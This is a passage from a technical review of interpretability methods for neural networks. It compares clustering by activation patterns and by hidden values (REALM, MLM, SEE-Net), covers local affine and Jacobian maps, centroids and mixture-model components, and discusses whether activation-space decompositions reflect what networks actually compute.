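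The last step is a logistic regression, the explanatory gate, that predicts an input's cluster directly from its features. The gate's coefficients show why an input belongs to a cluster, and a second set of coefficients shows what drives the prediction there. In California Housing, a data set of house prices by neighbourhood, house age has a coefficient of +0.74 in one cluster and −0.33 in another.

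### Clustering hidden values instead

Two earlier methods from the same research group at Pennsylvania State University cluster the values of hidden units. Seo, Lin and Li (2021), in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks* (MLM), fit a Gaussian mixture to the outputs of each hidden layer separately. Inputs that fall in the same cluster at every layer form a group. For Bike Sharing, a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, they used 100 clusters in each of three layers. Of the million possible combinations, 1,712 occurred.

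MLM first groups the data by location in activation space. It then fits a linear model to each group, using the group's own data and 100 artificial points labelled by the network. Finally, it merges groups by function, combining those whose linear models make similar predictions on each other's points. This reduced the 1,712 groups to 150.

Seo and colleagues reason that the network should be approximately linear within a small enough cluster of hidden values, but the clustering doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a ReLU unit outputs 0 for one input, 0.1 for a second and 6 for a third. Clustering by value would group the first two, although the unit is off for the first and on for the second, whereas clustering by pattern would group the last two, because the unit applies the same affine function to both. Inputs with the same pattern can therefore be put in different MLM groups.

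MLM assigns new inputs without using the network, so that the assignment is interpretable too. It fits a Gaussian to the inputs in each original group and weights the linear models by the resulting probabilities. Any match between the groups and the network's regions can be lost at this point, because the Gaussians describe the inputs and not the hidden layers.

The second method is SEE-Net, which Seo and Li (2024) describe in *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net*. It also combines clusters of hidden values across layers, but uses gradient descent on the prediction error to learn the clusters and how to merge them. It then trains a logistic regression to reproduce the groups from simple features, and refits the linear models to work with that regression. In Seo and Li's tests, replacing the network's assignments with the logistic ones did not change accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR10, the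 AUC (the same measure as AUROC, here averaged over classes) fell from 0.859 to 0.775.

### Predictive accuracy

Cheng and colleagues compared the three methods on Bike Sharing, California Housing and Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from terrain. REALM used 50, 150 and 30 clusters respectively. The first two columns give the root-mean-square error (lower is better), and the last gives the AUC. All figures are averages over five runs.

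| Model | Bike Sharing | California Housing | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| Student | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| SEE-Net, assignments from the network | 269.2 | 0.663 | 0.988 |
| SEE-Net, final model | 263.0 | 3.893 | 0.924 |
| MLM before merging | 875.5 | 0.651 | 0.816 |
| MLM after merging | 823.2 | 0.682 | – |
| One linear model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |

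REALM was more accurate than a single linear model and the final versions of both other methods. Most of the drop in accuracy from the teacher came after distillation, since the student was nearly as accurate as the teacher. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, was more accurate than REALM on all three data sets.

REALM nearly matched its teacher on MNIST and had a higher AUC than SEE-Net's final model on MNIST, CIFAR10 and a set of 3,670 flower photographs. Its linear models for images use features from the student's learned convolutional layer instead of pixels, so their coefficients are harder to interpret than those for tabular data.

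### Patterns against values

These results are only weak evidence that patterns are a better basis for clustering than hidden values. MLM's errors on Bike Sharing are over four times that of a single linear model, which suggests that the method failed to fit. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to instability in their setup. Seo and colleagues had reported MLM errors of 60.9 before merging and 66.7 after. Their neural network also had a much lower error (47.6, against 89.5 for Cheng and colleagues' teacher), so the two papers' figures for this data set aren't comparable.

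The two papers' results are closer to comparable for California Housing, where their networks had nearly equal errors of 0.517 and 0.515. Seo and colleagues reported errors of 0.570 with 64 groups and 0.584 after merging them into 30, both lower than REALM's 0.608 with 150 clusters. The features and data splits differed slightly, but whether patterns or values do better on this data set seems to depend on who ran MLM.

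The methods also differ in how they assign new inputs. REALM still runs the student network to obtain a pattern, while MLM and the final SEE-Net assign inputs without using a hidden layer. REALM is more fairly compared with the version of SEE-Net whose assignments come from the network, which did better than REALM on Covertype and worse on the other two data sets.

A direct comparison would cluster one student network's hidden values and, separately, its on/off states, keeping the number of clusters, the method of assigning new inputs and the linear models the same. None of Cheng and colleagues' ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a method) makes this comparison.

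They compared the partitions themselves only on artificial data. They drew 2,000 points from a square and gave them a response made of five flat pieces: a central square and four trapezoids around it. Each method had to find five groups. REALM's borders followed the true ones most closely. SEE-Net's cut across them, and MLM missed nearly all of the central and right-hand pieces. However, this was one data set judged by eye, and the true pieces were defined by the data rather than by a network.

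Cheng and colleagues point out that, unlike the earlier methods, REALM never separates inputs with the same activation pattern. This matters only if some recorded inputs share a pattern, and the paper doesn't report how often that happens in its students. If nearly every input has its own pattern, MLM's groups are also unions of regions on the recorded data. In practice, the methods then differ in which inputs they treat as close, because REALM compares units' on/off states while MLM and SEE-Net use the size of each unit's response.

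### How much the clusters contribute

One ablation replaced the linear model in each cluster with a constant, either the average response or the class frequencies of the cluster's training inputs. Accuracy fell on all six data sets. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the assignment step isn't mainly responsible for the predictions. The experiment shows that the linear models contribute to accuracy, but it doesn't test whether the activation patterns do. Testing that would require keeping the linear models and changing the clusters, for example by running K-means on the inputs or by using patterns from an untrained student of the same width. Such clusters might work nearly as well.

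Another ablation, a variant called REALM-EG, provides some evidence on this point. It uses the explanatory gate to assign the inputs and refits the linear models to those assignments, so the clusters' borders no longer follow the student's hyperplanes. The largest loss in accuracy was 1.6 percent, on the flower photographs, and the errors on Bike Sharing and California Housing fell slightly.

On most data sets, this could simply mean that the gate reproduces the original clusters. Its AUC for predicting them (0.5 is chance) was 0.988 on Bike Sharing and 1.000 on Covertype, but only 0.738 on California Housing. The gate reproduced the 150 California Housing clusters poorly, and the predictions were still slightly better. At least on this data set, accurate prediction doesn't depend on having borders where the student's units switch.

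### Finer partitions and less stable assignments

With more clusters, each linear model has to approximate a smaller part of the function, but it also has fewer inputs to learn from. Small changes to an input are also more likely to move it into another cluster. Cheng and colleagues analyse this for an idealised case in which each cluster has a linear score and the highest score wins. Let $m$ be the winner's lead over the runner-up, $\sigma_g$ the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added to each feature, and $B_v$ the greatest length of any cluster's score vector. The probability that the noise changes the assignment is at most

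$$\exp\!\left(-\frac12\Big(\frac{m}{2\sigma_g B_v}-\sqrt{2\log(K-1)}\Big)_+^2\right),$$

where the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. If $m/(2\sigma_g B_v)=5$, the bound is 0.4 percent for five clusters, 1.5 percent for ten and about 19 percent for 150. This holds the lead fixed. In practice, dividing the space more finely would probably shrink it too, which would make assignments less stable still.

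The finest mixture keeps a separate map for every region. In Barua and colleagues' three-layer network for Iris flowers, half of the test flowers were within 0.109 of the nearest unit's boundary. This distance is measured in the space of that unit's inputs, and the original features have a standard deviation of 1. An explanation based on a single region can therefore stop applying after a small change.

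Cheng and colleagues tested between 5 and 200 clusters on every data set. On Bike Sharing, error was lowest at 10 clusters (134.7) and higher on either side, as one would expect from such a trade-off. Results on California Housing and Covertype kept improving up to 200 clusters. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell steadily as the number of clusters grew, and on MNIST it hardly changed.

They compare these results with the ratio $n/(Kp\log p)$ for $n$ training inputs, $K$ clusters and $p$ features, which should be large if each linear model has enough data. The ratio doesn't predict the best number of clusters. Results on Bike Sharing were best at a ratio of 19.9, while results on California Housing were still improving when the ratio had fallen to 4.0.

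These experiments measure accuracy, not stability, so they don't test the bound. A test would add noise to the inputs and count how many change cluster. The theory's account of explanations also assumes that only a few features matter in each cluster, so that the LASSO penalty can find them. But the fitted models kept almost all the features. In the largest cluster, they kept an average of 17.3 of 19 on Bike Sharing and all 54 on Covertype.

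The earlier methods had mixed results on the same trade-off. MLM's test error on Bike Sharing kept falling as Seo and colleagues allowed more groups, but they note that with very small groups the method behaves like nearest-neighbour prediction, which explains little. Seo and Li found that SEE-Net became less accurate when it had too many groups.

### The student's regions and the teacher's

REALM is meant to explain the teacher network, but its clusters are unions of the student's regions. Two networks can compute the same function with different regions. For example, a teacher might compute $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ and a student $\max(0,x-1)-\max(0,1-x)+1$. Both expressions equal $x$ everywhere, but the teacher's units switch at 0 and the student's at 1. The inputs −1 and 0.5 therefore share an activation pattern only in the student, and 0.5 and 2 share one only in the teacher.

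A perfect copy of the teacher would have to change its local affine map wherever the teacher's changes. A student with one hidden layer often can't do this, because each of its units changes the map by the same amount along an entire hyperplane, while boundaries from a teacher's deeper layers can bend, as the second-layer unit's boundary does in the small network. The student can only approximate a bent boundary with several straight ones. Chu and colleagues warned in 2018 that explanations from a simpler imitation never fully match the original network's mechanism.

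The mixture also differs from the student. Cheng and colleagues take REALM's accuracy as support for the student being approximately affine within each cluster. But they fit the linear models mainly to the correct answers, not to the student's outputs, so a linear model could be accurate in a cluster where the student's map varies a lot. On Bike Sharing, the triangle inequality implies that the root-mean-square difference between REALM's predictions and the student's is at least $142.3-90.4$, or about 52 rentals per hour.

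It is also unclear which part of a network the patterns behind the image clusters describe. Cheng and colleagues found that their ten MNIST clusters differed in writing style rather than matching the ten digits. One contained strongly slanted 1s and another thin upright 1s, and the 3s also varied in style between clusters. He and colleagues found that a first layer's patterns predicted the class badly, unlike the patterns of whole networks. The student's single hidden layer follows one convolutional layer, so its patterns may be more like an early layer's than like those of the teacher's last layers.

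One could test whether the clusters also describe the teacher by recording its activation patterns and Jacobians on the same test inputs. The chance-corrected scores and the Jacobian variance share would then measure how well the clusters match them, with K-means clusters of the inputs as a baseline. Even if the match were good, only an intervention on the teacher's activations could test whether its later layers use the grouping.

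## What agreement or disagreement means for interpretation

A researcher who labels a component "emotions" usually wants to conclude something about the network, such as that the later layers treat the component's activations alike, or that moving an activation along one of the component's loadings has a consistent effect. Both conclusions depend on the local affine maps of the later layers, so downstream regions matter more here than upstream ones.

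### One region, one map

Suppose a component equals a single downstream region with the map $(A,c)$. An activation in the component is its centre plus factors plus noise, so the output is

$$f(\mu+\Lambda z+\varepsilon)=(A\mu+c)+A\Lambda z+A\varepsilon .$$

The first term is the output at the centre, and the columns of $A\Lambda$ are the effects of the loadings. The formula predicts the result of any intervention exactly, as long as the activation stays in the region. The component's axes are arbitrary in the mixture, but a singular value decomposition of $A\Lambda$ picks out specific axes and ranks them by their effect on the output.

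Even if the components match the regions perfectly, interpreting a component also requires the map the network applies in its region. In the small network with output $\max(0,v)$, take a component centred at $(2,3)$, where the output is $x+y-4$. If its main loading is along $(1,-1)$, most of the variation in the component has no effect on the output. A label based on the contexts at the two ends of that loading would describe a real difference between inputs, but one that does not change the output.

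If a component matched an upstream region, we could explain where its activations come from. The network would produce them all by applying the same affine map to the inputs in that region, so we could trace each loading back to a change in the input. We would still not know what the network does with the activations next.

Language models lack exact regions, but each input has an exact linear map. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* obtains this map by freezing the input-dependent parts of the gates, attention and normalisation. The resulting map reproduces the model's output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covers several model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

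This map explains one output, but it doesn't predict how the output changes with the input, because the frozen parts change too. For example, a swish unit with output $x\,\sigma(x)$ has a gate value of 0.731 at $x=1$. If $x$ rises to 1.1, holding the gate at 0.731 gives an increase of 0.073, while the true increase is 0.094. One such map could explain a whole component only if the frozen parts stayed nearly constant throughout it.

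### Similar maps and their average

A component that covers several regions has no single map, but we can use the average of its maps and measure the error. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point out a case where the average is the best possible choice. If $x$ has a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb E[J(x)]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(x),x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}.$$

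The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear approximation to $f$. Yan and colleagues apply the theorem to all of a layer's activations at once. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that such activations are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few very large values. The theorem suits an MFA component better because the component is a Gaussian, although the activations assigned to it may not be Gaussian.

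The error of the linear approximation depends on where the component lies relative to the region boundaries. For a single ReLU and a Gaussian centred on its boundary, the average slope is 0.5, and the approximation explains 73 percent of the variance in the output. If the centre is two standard deviations inside the "on" region, the average slope is 0.98 and the approximation explains 99.5 percent. A component can therefore cross a boundary with little error if few of its activations lie on the other side.

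When the activations are not Gaussian, the average map $\bar J$ can differ from the least-squares slope $W^*$. Half of a component's activations might lie at $-1$ and half at $3$, with the ReLU's boundary at zero. The average slope is 0.5, but the line through the two points has slope 0.75. With the best offset, the mean squared error of the average map is

$$\varepsilon^2+\operatorname{tr}\big[(W^*-\bar J)\,C\,(W^*-\bar J)^\top\big],$$

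where $\varepsilon^2$ is the error that remains with the best slope and $C$ is the covariance of the activations. In the example, $\varepsilon^2$ is zero and the second term is $0.25^2\times4=0.25$. (Yan and colleagues leave $C$ out of their formula, which is correct only if the covariance is the identity.) They measured both kinds of error in Qwen3-8B, and both shrank as the starting layer moved closer to the output.

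The average can have a small prediction error and still describe the individual maps poorly. In one region the map might stretch the first axis by 4 and the second by 1, and in another region it might do the reverse. The average stretches both axes by 2.5, although each region's map stretches one axis four times as much as the other. Ostrow and colleagues prove this for larger matrices and show a similar mismatch in four language models. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians from 96 texts, and the average differed markedly from the individual Jacobians in its singular values and vectors.

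They also define a measure that can show whether averaging is reasonable for a particular direction $v$. Ignoring their extra averaging over token positions, it is

$$\rho(v)=\frac{\|\mathbb E[Jv]\|}{\mathbb E\|Jv\|}.$$

They call this context coherence. It is 1 if the effects of $v$ all point the same way, and 0 if they cancel out. Restricting the average to one component's activations would show whether a loading's effect points in a consistent direction there. The size of the effect can still vary when coherence is high. In the example with two stretches, the first axis has a coherence of 1 although its effect is four times as large in one region as in the other. The share of Jacobian variance between components detects such differences in size.

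### Components that cut across different maps

With very different maps, even the average effect of a loading can be misleading. In the small network, take a component centred at $(3,1)$ with one loading, along the vertical axis:

| Point | Active first-layer units | Output | Effect of a small step up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,3)$ | first only | 2 | +1 |
| $(3,1)$ | both | 1 | 0 |
| $(3,-1)$ | second only | 2 | −1 |

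The output doubles at either end, but the average effect of a small step up is zero, so the average map incorrectly predicts that the loading doesn't matter. A researcher who compared the two ends would name the loading after the difference between high and low values of $y$, even though the network responds the same way to both. The component correctly describes how the activations vary, but its label would be wrong about how the network uses that variation.

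A mixture model's description of the activations may be useful for tasks such as finding similar texts or noticing unusual inputs, but it doesn't support claims about the network's computation without a separate test.

### Structure that the network does not use

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that such mismatches are likely whenever researchers decompose one layer's activations in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the activations, from features of the model, which make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible.

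In their simplest example, a model takes two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but it treats them as independent. Its activations also lie on a curve, and a mixture would cover this curve with charts. Those charts would describe a fact about the data that the model never uses. Even a model that does use a curve might need fine distinctions only on a few stretches of it, and the mixture's charts may not be narrow there.

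Another of their examples involves blue and red squares and circles. Suppose the later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents would learn one for each combination, because then only one latent is active at a time instead of two. An SAE can avoid this if several colours and shapes occur together. With three of each, six latents are active if colours and shapes have separate latents, and nine are active if each pair has its own. A mixture, which assigns each activation to a single component, can represent colour and shape separately only if one component covers all the combinations and has one factor for colour and another for shape.

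The fourth example shows that even good agreement can be insufficient. Ten ReLU units receive a number $x$, and fixed output weights $w$ combine their activations to approximate $x^2$. The activations lie on a chain of straight segments in ten dimensions, with a corner wherever a unit switches on or off. A mixture with one factor per component could match these segments, and hence the upstream regions, exactly. The local affine map after the units is the same everywhere, so the components also pass any test for constant maps. But only the direction $w$ affects the output, and the mixture does not identify it. A reader who tried Chughtai and Bushnaq's example pointed out that PCA on the gradients can recover $w$, because they are all multiples of it.

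Experiments confirm that the share of variance a feature explains is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. In *Representation biases* (2025), a network had to classify inputs by two features, one easy to compute and one hard. The easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5 percent, although they had similar roles in the task. An MFA with few factors per component could leave the hard feature in its noise term. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction with a large and consistent effect can explain an arbitrarily small share of the activations' variance.

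Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens in trained and randomised transformers. In trained models the spread grew with depth, while latents from randomised models tended to respond to one token or a few. A mixture's narrow components, such as the one for "National", may therefore reflect structure already present in the text. The broad components are more likely to reflect something the network has learned, although this alone doesn't show that later layers use them.

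Activations are still useful despite these arguments. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which parts correspond to mechanisms the model uses on real inputs. Its method therefore ties each part of the weights to an activation feature. One reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq made a related objection: we can't tell anything about the safety of a classifier that separates A from B from its weights unless we know what A and B are. A mixture can help us find out, because we can read the texts assigned to each component.

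Other readers argued that intervening on a feature and checking that the output changes is enough. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that this is some evidence, but it can't distinguish the model's own feature from a nearby direction. Some readers also saw no harm in describing a model in terms its computation doesn't use, if people understand those terms better. The reply was that the raw neurons are also a faithful description, and a decomposition is meant to improve on them. Chughtai and Bushnaq concede that their examples are not conclusive. The examples show that a mismatch is possible, but not how common it is.

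### Features as directions among centroids

Walker and colleagues propose replacing activations with the network's region centroids. Under their Linear Centroids Hypothesis, features are linear directions in the space of centroids. A region's centroid is the transposed Jacobian times the all-ones vector $\mathbf 1$, which equals the gradient of the sum of the outputs, so one backward pass computes it without listing any regions. Inputs with similar centroids go through similar maps in at least this one respect, even if their activations are far apart.

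Within one layer, the difference between two neighbouring regions' centroids is perpendicular to the boundary between them. In the two-unit layer, regions 11 and 10 have centroids $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, whose difference $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to the line $x-y=1$. So if the centroids of a row of neighbouring regions lie on a line, the boundaries between those regions are parallel. Walker and colleagues trained a small network to tell the inside of a star from the outside. Region boundaries stacked up along the star's edges, and the centroids of points on an edge fell along a line.

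They used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, to test whether centroids filter out irrelevant features. They coloured the pictures in ten colours and varied how strongly colour correlated with the type of clothing. At each of six levels of correlation, they trained five networks, each with three convolutional layers and a two-layer classifier. They then trained linear probes (simple linear classifiers) to predict the colour from either the activations entering the classifier or the classifier's centroids. The probes could read the colour from the activations even when it was random and therefore useless for the task, but could read it from the centroids only to the extent that it was relevant.

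The result for random colours supports Chughtai and Bushnaq's concern, because an irrelevant feature stays readable in activations. The rise in accuracy with correlation is weaker evidence that centroids represent colour when the network uses it. If the colour follows the type of clothing in a fraction $p$ of the pictures and is random in the rest, a probe that detects only the type of clothing can predict the colour with accuracy $p+(1-p)/10$, which is 55 percent at $p=0.5$. To separate the two explanations, we would need to test the probes on pictures whose colour doesn't match their type.

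Walker and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on either activations or centroids from Meta's vision model DINOv2, using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Probes that predicted the class of new images from the SAE's latents were more accurate when the SAE was trained on centroids, and more of that SAE's latents fired on those images. The probes were also more accurate with centroids on a set of ten dog breeds. In one example, the images with the most similar latents showed dogs of the same breed for both SAEs, but only the centroid SAE also matched the position of the head.

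Walker and colleagues also compared SAEs from DINOv2 with SAEs from DINOv3. With centroids, most features in the first model had a close counterpart in the second. With activations, many had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to their best match, and they take these features to be spurious. But SAEs can learn different features even when the model and the data are the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, shared only 30 percent of their features. A missing counterpart may therefore reflect how SAEs train rather than how the model works.

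Walker and colleagues built probes for Llama-3.1-8B from the difference between the average vector for texts with likely next tokens and the average for texts with unlikely ones. They then tested the probes on true and false statements. Probes on layer 12's centroids did better than probes on its activations. They conclude that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. However, true statements are often more plausible than false ones, so a probe that had learned only plausibility could also separate the two.

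Centroids can also help find important neurons. In GPT2-Large, Walker and colleagues altered each neuron in layer 31 and measured how much the centroid changed. A neuron that earlier research had linked to predicting the word "an" ranked at about the 99.8th percentile. Because this result concerns a known mechanism, it is more direct evidence of a link between centroids and computation than the SAE comparisons are.

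None of these experiments involves fitted mixtures, but centroids would be a convenient way to test them because a centroid has only as many entries as an activation, far fewer than the full Jacobian. A researcher could measure how much of the centroids' variance lies between mixture components, with K-means as a baseline. Extracting centroids took about 12 percent longer than extracting activations for DINOv2 and five times as long for Llama.

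### Information that centroids lack

A region's cell in a power diagram depends on its centroid and its weight, which Walker and colleagues call its radius. They leave the radii for future research. The centroids determine each wall's tilt, but the wall's position also depends on the radii. When the second-layer unit's bias changed from −1 to −3 in the earlier example, its boundary moved, but the two centroids stayed at $(1,1)$ and the origin. We therefore can't tell from the centroids alone whether a component's border coincides with such a boundary. We would also have to compute the radii or check which activations lie on each side.

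Adding up the outputs loses more information. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

both have the centroid $(1,1)$. The first leaves two features as they are and the second swaps them. If the two outputs stood for "true" and "false", these maps would give opposite answers, and a component that mixed them would still have perfectly uniform centroids. Similar centroids are therefore necessary for similar maps, but not sufficient.

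The sum is an especially odd choice for a classifier's final scores, because the predicted probabilities depend only on differences between the scores. Adding the same amount to every score changes the sum but not the predictions. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the scores add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the column sums of the last weight matrix, which the centroid depends on. (Walker and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which can change these sums because it scales each weight's step separately.) The centroids in the clothing experiment may therefore mostly reflect which hidden units were on and what those units responded to in the activation, rather than which classes' scores they raised.

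Replacing $\mathbf 1$ with a different vector would avoid some of these problems. For a classifier, we could use the vector that takes the difference between two classes' scores. In a language model, if $w$ is the vector that the model uses to compute a token's score from its final activation, then $J^\top w$ is the direction that most increases that score. The Jacobian lens, another recent method, builds its directions the same way but averages the Jacobian over many contexts. Using several such vectors would distinguish maps that share a centroid.

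### The case for directions

Many interpretability researchers think that directions are the meaningful objects and that nonlinear functions are only steps between them. On this view, a layer combines meaningful directions and applies its nonlinearity to produce new ones, and the task is to interpret both sets of directions and explain how the layer gets from one to the other. Critics of Black and colleagues' polytope lens have pointed out that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so the existence of polytopes is not evidence that they carry meaning.

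The critics also argue that normalisation should favour representations that encode meaning in direction. Before a transformer layer reads the residual stream, it rescales the vector to a standard length. The activations $x$ and $2x$ then give the layer the same input, although without rescaling they could lie in different regions. The scale also depends on everything else in the residual stream, so it is hard for the network to control. Black and colleagues accepted that this argument was plausible, but replied that each layer is still nonlinear after the rescaling. They also noted that if all boundaries pass through the origin, every region is a cone, and the two views nearly coincide. A mixture component is not a cone, so it could contain $x$ and exclude $2x$ even if the next layer treats them identically.

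Directions are also easier to combine than regions. If one direction stands for "duck" and another for "sunny day", their sum might represent a duck on a sunny day, but there is no obvious way to add two regions. Black and colleagues conceded that a group of regions may represent a whole combination of features, which clustering can't separate into individual features. They suggested looking for directions in the space of activation patterns instead.

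Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute the success of linear methods to constraints in the architecture. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* goes further, suggesting that networks may be close to linear overall. If so, the remaining difficulty would be superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and the local maps would differ so little that it would hardly matter where a component's borders are.

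The Jacobian lens provides the most direct evidence that some directions keep their effects across many regions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) averages the Jacobian from a layer to the final layer over a thousand texts and uses that one matrix in every context. The paper averages because a Jacobian from a single text mixes a concept's general effect with its particular use in that text. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method turned intermediate activations into relevant words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "halfway" while the model was counting to five. When the representations that the lens identifies were suppressed, models could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

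One average map per layer could not do this if the effects of all directions varied from region to region. But Ostrow and colleagues show that the method favours directions whose effects are large and consistent, so its success shows that such directions exist, not that most directions behave this way. The representations it identifies account for at most 10 percent of the activations' variance. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly uninterpretable, as Yan and colleagues would expect, because more nonlinear layers follow and a single linear map has larger errors.

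Interventions can also succeed when components don't match regions. Steering an activation to a centroid moves it to a new point, and the result depends on the network's output there, however many region boundaries lie between the two points. Shafran and colleagues' steering results are therefore compatible with almost any relation between components and regions.

Exact regions may also be too small to have a meaning of their own, because many contain only one recorded input. Any general explanation has to ignore most of the boundaries. This is a strong objection to using single regions as units of explanation, but a weaker one to comparing local maps, because that comparison ignores boundaries where the map changes little.

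### Where the two views predict different results

The views differ most clearly in what they predict when the same direction is added to activations in different places. One loading in the "National" component promotes words such as "League" and "Football". If directions carry the meaning, adding this loading to activations from unrelated components should promote sports words there too. If its effect depends on the local map, it should promote them only in or near its own component. The amount added has to be small enough to keep the activations realistic, because a large amount could fail to promote these words under either view.

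We could also use the same texts to fit an average map for the whole layer, one for each mixture component and one for each K-means cluster. We would then use each map to predict how small changes to new activations affect the output. If directions have the same effects everywhere, the separate maps should predict hardly any better than the single map, at least for directions that represent concepts. If mixture components capture differences in how the network uses its activations, their maps should predict better than the K-means maps. Early layers are the best ones to test, because late layers are close to linear under either view.

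The coloured pictures of clothing allow an easier test of whether mixtures pick up structure that the network doesn't use. A researcher could fit an MFA to the activations that enter the classifier when the colours are random. If components separate red shirts from blue ones, the mixture has divided the activations by something irrelevant to the task. The classifier's Jacobians for the same pictures would then show whether its local maps also differ by colour. If they don't, merging the components that differ only in colour should leave the average maps almost as accurate as before.
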